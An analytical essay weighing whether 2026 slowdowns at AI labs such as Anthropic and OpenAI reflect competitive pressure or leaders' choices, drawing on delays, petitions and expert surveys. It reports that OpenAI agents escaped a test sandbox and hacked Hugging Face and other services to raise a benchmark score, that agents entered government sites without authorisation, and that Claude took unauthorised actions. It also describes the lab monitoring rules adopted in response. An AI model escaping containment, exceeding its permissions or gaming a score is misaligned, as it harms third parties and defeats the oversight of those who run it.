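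The Mythos delay may not have slowed Anthropic's research. Labs use their newest models internally before they sell them, so a company can hold back a product and still race. Releasing a tool that finds unknown flaws in everybody's software could also have brought lawsuits or a quick government response. Axios writes that the April announcement prompted the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. If Anthropic hoped the delay would prevent government intervention, it didn't. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the government ordered the models shut down three days after their launch.

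A chief executive with no interest in safety might therefore also have delayed Mythos for at least a few weeks. A four-month delay is harder to explain that way, particularly at a company that had just said it couldn't promise to hold back alone.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and broken into other companies' systems. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a test of their hacking skills. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services that OpenAI didn't name.

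OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. On 18 August it said that its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" were still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks. Labs use it to turn models into capable agents, so the pause affected one of the most commercially valuable kinds of training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety.

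The company then set rules for monitoring its more capable models when they use tools. TechSpot reports that it aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of any suspicious activity. If staff can't dismiss a possible breach as a false alarm within another 30 minutes, the activity must stop. The extra compute for this monitoring is a continuing expense and may well cost more than the two-week pause.

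OpenAI was soon moving fast again. By early September it had announced a new model, Astra. Later that month it disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions in other cases, including by entering government websites without authorisation, and it paused training its most advanced models once more. On 28 September it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. By early December the company had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

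The summer pause contradicts the strongest neorealist claim, that a lab can never risk stopping while others continue. Anthropic doesn't seem to have joined that pause. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on 1 September, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that the company paused some of its own training only after Claude, too, had taken unauthorised actions. Anthropic had said that it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards.

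But these pauses are poor evidence that leaders matter. Altman had been a leading advocate of faster AI development, while Amodei had founded a company to make AI safe, yet both paused part of their training after their own agents misbehaved. Most plausible leaders of either company would probably have done the same after one of their AI systems broke into somebody else's computers. Their situation seems to have mattered more than their characters, but they were responding to an accident, and competition gave them a reason not to pause.

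This fits Evans and Gilpatric's model, in which companies take more care when they mainly fear an accident. The attack on Hugging Face made accidents seem much more likely without changing the number of rivals or their strength. Fear of the government may have had a similar effect. OpenAI announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so it had an obvious reason to look careful. Either way, the caution could fade as companies forget the attack or new rules become less likely.

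### An accord, and a lab that sped up

OpenAI, Anthropic and four other American companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. Amodei had just committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access much like an employee's. He writes that the accord called for similar steps in the rest of the industry. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators.

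An accord could change the structure of the race if it gave each lab confidence that the others would slow down. This one has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so a neorealist would expect it to produce little beyond inspections that barely burden the labs. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) fits that expectation. It reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as in the previous year.

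On its face, this is the best evidence for the structural account. Amodei had called for slower progress more forcefully than any other lab head. The founders control the company, so shareholders couldn't have dismissed him for slowing down. If even he sped up, perhaps nobody in his position could have avoided it.

Two things weaken the comparison with the previous year. First, Amodei made his call in mid-September, so the comparison mostly covers months before it, and a large company can't change course in seven weeks. Second, AI systems now do much of Anthropic's research, which could hide a slowdown. Suppose a lab advanced at a speed of 1 last year, and AI assistance would have raised this to 3. A leader who held it to 2 would have cut the lab's speed by a third, but an outsider would see it double. Amodei wrote in his September essay that even under a slower pace "progress will still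 seem fast".

A less charitable reading is based on a chief executive's motives rather than competitive structure. He may sincerely want the whole industry to slow down and still want his own company to win, so he can ask for rules that bind everybody while going as fast as he likes until they come. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its hand forced in ways that aren't obvious.

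### Two delays in one day

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

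*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety. In March, Olson counted about 170 safety staff at Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, 100 more would be an increase of almost 60%. However, the move is still only a plan, and some of the engineers may work on computer security, which Olson may not have counted.

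Some reports made the delay sound larger than it was. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Stopping releases would reduce the company's sales immediately. Delaying pretraining keeps its current products on the market and frees chips for other work, but hurts the company later, when its next model arrives late.

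A six-week delay may still be considerable. If progress depends on research compute and research compute doubles every year, falling six weeks behind is like losing about 8% of it. A lab that put 6% of its research compute into safety could have raised the share to about 13% and fallen behind by the same amount. So if Anthropic can withstand this delay, it could probably also have withstood doubling its safety share. A lab that kept the higher share would stay about six weeks behind where it would otherwise have been, rather than losing another six weeks every year, as long as its compute kept growing at the same rate. This matters because a neorealist might argue that a company can survive one delay but not a new one every year.

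A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. Deciding to delay a frontier model takes longer than that, so OpenAI must have made its decision earlier. Anthropic's delay had also begun before the announcement. The companies may have agreed privately, or each may have guessed what the other was doing. They may also have reacted separately to the same developments, such as their agents' misbehaviour over the summer and the growing prospect of new laws.

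If one lab waited for the other before accepting a delay, its restraint depended on its rival's, and the case supports a moderate version of the structural account. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition stating that no lab could slow down alone under such intense competition. Anthropic had told investors much the same in its prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it. If the two labs decided independently, the case is better evidence for leaders' choices, since each would have accepted a delay without knowing that its closest rival was doing the same.

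Critics thought that both companies had done too little. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects that many years of slowdown would be necessary to make the risk very small. Six weeks is almost nothing by that standard, though it is a real sacrifice compared with what the company had promised. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction and argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. Amodei rejects such a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

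### How long restraint lasts

| Period | Lab | What it held back | Length | After an incident of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Anthropic | First version of Claude | About six months | No |
| First half of 2026 | Anthropic | General access to Mythos | Four months | No |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Some training | Two weeks, and longer for the largest runs | Yes |
| Around August 2026 | Anthropic | Some training | Not known | Yes |
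| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Not known | Yes |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not known | Partly: the model fell short of OpenAI's standard |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No |
| Autumn 2026 | OpenAI | A similar step with its next flagship model | Not known | Not known |

Restraint was more common than a strict neorealist would expect, and seven of the eight cases fell within a single year. Both labs also gave something up by holding back, and neither has lost its place among the leading developers. But no delay of known length lasted more than about six months, and strong evidence against the structural account would require a delay of a year or more.

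The same short delays are awkward for classical realists, whose account would be weaker if every attempt at restraint collapsed within months. Most of these attempts seem to have ended because the lab finished the work it had paused for, which isn't a collapse. Still, labs may be choosing delays they know are short enough to keep them competitive. Amodei puts American labs a few months apart and Chinese models rarely more than 6–12 months behind them. All the known delays are about as long as the gap between American labs or shorter, and none lasted 12 months. This pattern is consistent with labs making different choices within limits set by competition.

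It is harder to say how labs respond when rivalry eases. OpenAI's pause in the summer should have taken some pressure off Anthropic, and a neorealist would expect Anthropic to have used the time for safety. Anthropic apparently stopped only after its own incident, so it seems to have been responding more to danger than to its rival. But a rival's pause changes the structure of the race only if others expect it to last, and for most of that period Anthropic couldn't have known how long OpenAI would hold back its largest training runs.

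January could provide a clearer case. If OpenAI resumes work on its flagship model while Anthropic decides that its own safeguards still aren't good enough, the structural account predicts that Anthropic will start pretraining within weeks anyway. If Amodei instead extends the delay while OpenAI moves ahead, he will have done what Anthropic said in February it could not promise to do.

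## What leaders, employees and experts say is the cause

AI company leaders know more than anyone else about the pressure they are under. They also have the most to gain from persuading the public of a particular explanation of it, so their testimony requires caution.

### Amodei's two explanations

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei sounded like a neorealist when he blamed commercial incentives for a race to the bottom. In his next essay, in November, he sounded like a classical realist when he wrote that how dangerous AI turns out to be is largely up to its builders and the societies that regulate them. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

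The two essays conflict less than this suggests. In September, Amodei wrote only that a race to the bottom "can make these risks more acute", which describes competition as contributing to the risks without making them inevitable. Under his plan for pacing, a company can let in outside evaluators by itself, and Anthropic promised to do so. But he thinks that limits on speed need agreement among companies and eventually among governments, and that some of those agreements would be legally difficult without government support. He seems to think that companies can largely choose how careful their practices are, while structure largely determines the speed of the whole field.

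He also gives a structural reason for building AI at all. He argues that if Anthropic didn't build it, the world would lose the benefits or authoritarian powers would get the technology instead. This could be true even if Anthropic's leaders were entirely free to decide how the company behaves.

### Does the race to the top work?

Amodei uses the phrase "race to the top" to describe how one careful company can improve the others. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its responsible practices attract good researchers, so competitors copy those practices to hire such people themselves. Its public reports on risk help outsiders oversee the whole industry. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it.

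Most of this fits Waltz's theory. The European powers copied Prussia's general staff because they feared losing the next war, and labs would copy Anthropic because they feared losing employees. But competition can't reward a practice until some company adopts it, so if Amodei is right, the process still starts with a leader who chooses the practice for other reasons.

Cheap practices should spread this way much more easily than expensive ones. Suppose a practice costs a lab $20 million a year and attracts ten researchers who would otherwise have required an extra $5 million each. The lab comes out $30 million ahead, so its rivals have a good reason to do the same. If the practice costs $500 million, as a large increase in safety compute might, the savings on those ten researchers would cover only a tenth of it. Competition for staff could therefore help explain why so many companies now publish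 safety frameworks, but it would do little to raise the share of compute they spend on safety.

Amodei's evidence is that other companies became interested in Anthropic's practices after losing recruits to it. He asks those recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice, "X", attracted them. He doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check whether the interest led to anything. Mowshowitz worries that candidates praise X because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much X matters to recruits. Those companies might still adopt X as a result, though perhaps only until they noticed that it didn't help them hire.

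A critic provides somewhat better evidence, since someone who wants Anthropic to change course has little reason to flatter it. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls its strategy deeply flawed but concedes that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The bigger difficulty, which Amodei admits, is that a company can do more to improve other companies' practices if it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's example encourages other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, which isn't worth it if even the best practices are inadequate.

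Amodei's remarks on the race to the top are a better argument for Anthropic keeping up with other frontier labs than for getting ahead of them. In October, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, he wrote that the forces behind that race are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. In a November footnote, he wrote that they still work for a company that isn't leading, just not "quite as powerfully". The two remarks are compatible because several labs can be at the frontier while only one leads. To justify getting ahead, one would need to know how much influence a lab loses by following a few months behind and how much it speeds up the whole field by not doing so, and nobody seems to have measured either.

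### What people at OpenAI say

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, three days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until labs share safety standards. The same day, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

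Pachocki suggests that OpenAI has some choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on the essay, quotes Pachocki's statements that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and that "broader interventions are required". Pachocki also says OpenAI believes it could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it. OpenAI chose to give this a lower priority because it considers self-improving AI and automated alignment research more urgent. Mowshowitz thinks competition pushes labs in the same direction. Both urgency and competition could have influenced the decision, and we can't tell from it how much each one mattered.

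Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. He is saying what should happen, and business pressure could still be setting the pace.

In November, Altman and Greg Brockman credited competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and say these limits could loosen as safety techniques improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control of its future. Taken literally, this means that OpenAI would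 stop at some point even if its rivals carried on, which neorealists would not expect.

### The petition and the resignation

Employees have blamed competition more directly than their bosses have. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that by 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other labs had signed a petition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It says that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down.

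Saying that developers face pressure is a weaker claim than saying they have no choice, and some of the signatories' personal comments claim even less. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which could be true even if every one of them were able to stop. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Amodei and Pachocki, who both help set the pace of AI development, also signed the request for government help in controlling it.

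Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published an objection the same day. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), a Chinese report on the petition, reports that he considered talk of AI doom and centralised regulation the greater danger. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the petition. Both men work for the same company and face the same rivals, so Meta's competitive position can't explain why they disagree. It may still explain what Meta does, since Zuckerberg runs the company.

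In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, describing a reckless choice and saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. But Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and has stayed there, also wrote that the company was trying its best, and described people struggling with a very hard problem. Each man's account suits his decision to leave or stay, although Coxon gave up his job.

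### Seven trillion dollars

Some people in the industry think the money involved rules out restraint. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and are under pressure to justify them with better and better models. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. To profit from that investment, the labs will have to outpace their competitors.

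This is a good description of the pressure on a company once it has taken the money, but the company's leaders decide whether and when to sell shares. Karpf makes this point about Amodei, who he thinks "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand, so it could probably have waited.

### What the experts rated

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 experts, most of whom don't run AI companies. They took part in a Delphi study in late 2025, answering anonymously over three rounds. Between rounds, they read one another's ratings and reasons and could change their answers. For risks within their own expertise, they estimated how severe the harm would be over the next five years, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100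 billion in losses.

Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest score among 24 risks. The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophe in two scenarios, one where companies and governments carried on as usual and one where they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic efforts |
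|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These ratings are limited evidence about causes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defined competitive dynamics as an AI race that increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems. The definition already includes the claim that racing makes AI less safe, and the experts judged how much harm would follow. An expert who thinks leaders race because they want to win could give the same score as one who thinks they have no choice.

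The fall from 16.6% to 7% is a drop of more than half, compared with about 44% for dangerous capabilities, so the experts may think a race is easier to control than the technology itself. But the study deliberately kept its description of pragmatic efforts brief, so some experts may have imagined a few careful chief executives and others a treaty. According to the study, its design also can't separate how tractable a risk is from other reasons for a fall.

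The experts gave the developers of general-purpose AI a median of 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, and rated governments and regulators about as high. Responsibility covered how far an actor ought to lead, whether it had the skills and resources to act, and how much it contributed to the harm. The high scores count against the view that developers are helpless, though a lab could have the skill and money to act and still be afraid to use them while its rivals raced. The study's discussion roughly agrees, saying that developers have structural reasons not to act on their responsibility unless someone outside constrains them.

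The experts were anonymous, so they had less reason than a chief executive to protect their reputations. But they may not be independent witnesses, because few of them can have watched a lab set its safety budget, and many have probably read the same essays and interviews as everyone else.

### Whom each explanation suits

Leaders can use the race as an excuse. Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of the labs who posts as So8res (2026), describes the excuse in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*: executives say they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. He isn't certain that building AI on those terms is wrong, but he argues that anyone who does so has a greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. Landymore (2026) is less patient, writing "If only there was someone who could do something about it" in *Sam Altman Says He’s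 Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

Claiming to have a choice can be just as convenient, because it lets a leader take credit. In October, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published nine complaints about Anthropic, including its deals for $500 billion of compute and its withdrawal of the promise to pause. Constantin reports that Amodei responded by listing nine decisions that he said made AI safer but hurt the company. He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying Mythos. He also listed strict safeguards against biological weapons, which competitors use as a selling point against Anthropic, and support for SB 53, a California safety law.

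Amodei's list included Anthropic's support for export controls, which was not a sacrifice because the controls also hold back its Chinese competitors. He replied to the general suspicion by saying that people could suggest an ulterior motive for any of the nine decisions. That is true, and it is also why such a list can't settle the matter. In response to Calvin's complaints, he called the compute deals ordinary business and defended the new policy on pauses as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the other matters Calvin raised better, including a remark that "you can't do safety from second place" and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law.

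If Anthropic could give up much of its lead over Mythos and remain near the front, it had room to choose. That also makes it harder to blame competition for the decisions on Calvin's list, a conclusion he may not want.

Some critics also suspect that leading AI companies call for new rules to stop competitors from overtaking them. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that Amodei's talk of slowing the "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage.

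Karpf makes the most careful version of this case. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Banks accept resident supervisors because the government requires them to. He predicts that an evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices for a fifth of its employees' pay will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop Enron's fraud.

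Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay calls for governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and the November essay outlines a law. Amodei also wrote in November that a federal law should mostly set minimum requirements that states could add to, and that it should not weaken companies' liability for harm. Those positions could cost Anthropic money. But he took them after critics had attacked the company's draft bill, and they leave open who pays the evaluators.

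A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be a good rule. A market leader would favour a slowdown that bound everyone, whether or not AI was dangerous, because it would keep its lead. Its public support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of its motives, and how it responds to a particular bill is better evidence. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. If competition alone prevented OpenAI from being more careful, one would expect it to welcome audits that its competitors also had to undergo. OpenAI may have had other objections to those proposals, but its efforts fit poorly with the idea that labs would welcome restraints that applied to all of them.

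### Racing because the others will

On 8 September, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The next day, Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay, argued that a country that slows down while it is behind will never catch up. It dismissed third-party audits and mandatory standards as ways of turning a market lead into law. The commentary isn't a Chinese government statement, but officials in either country would feel vindicated by reading the other side's argument.

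Beliefs like these can help make themselves true. Suppose the heads of two labs would each slow down if they thought the other was at least 50% likely to do so too. Both have read many interviews in which people say that nobody can slow down, so they put the chance at 30% and keep racing. A year later, each has more evidence that the other won't slow down. If both had started at 60%, both would have slowed down, even with the same chips, investors and rivals. This can happen only if the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

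This kind of expectation is hard to classify as structure or choice. No single leader sets it, so each one sees it as part of the situation, like the number of rivals. But it consists of what leaders think about one another, and they change it whenever they speak or act. An executive who tells an interviewer that no lab can slow down alone describes the race but also gives other labs a reason to continue it.

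Public statements can also make it easier for labs to slow down. Schulman signed the petition partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need to coordinate. A lab head who privately wants to slow down may assume that other lab heads don't, and a thousand signatures from those labs' staff are a reason to reconsider. But statements are easy to make, so a delay that puts a lab at a disadvantage should persuade its rivals more.

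The belief also affects who works at the labs. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that people inside the companies keep asking themselves, "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" Those who decide they should stop tend to leave, as he and Coxon did. Those who stay are more likely to think the race is unavoidable, or at least that they should be in it, and the labs' next leaders will probably come from this group.

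A company that expects a race eventually signs contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of compute and tells investors that it will stay ahead. It will still have to pay for that compute even if its next chief executive thinks the race was avoidable.
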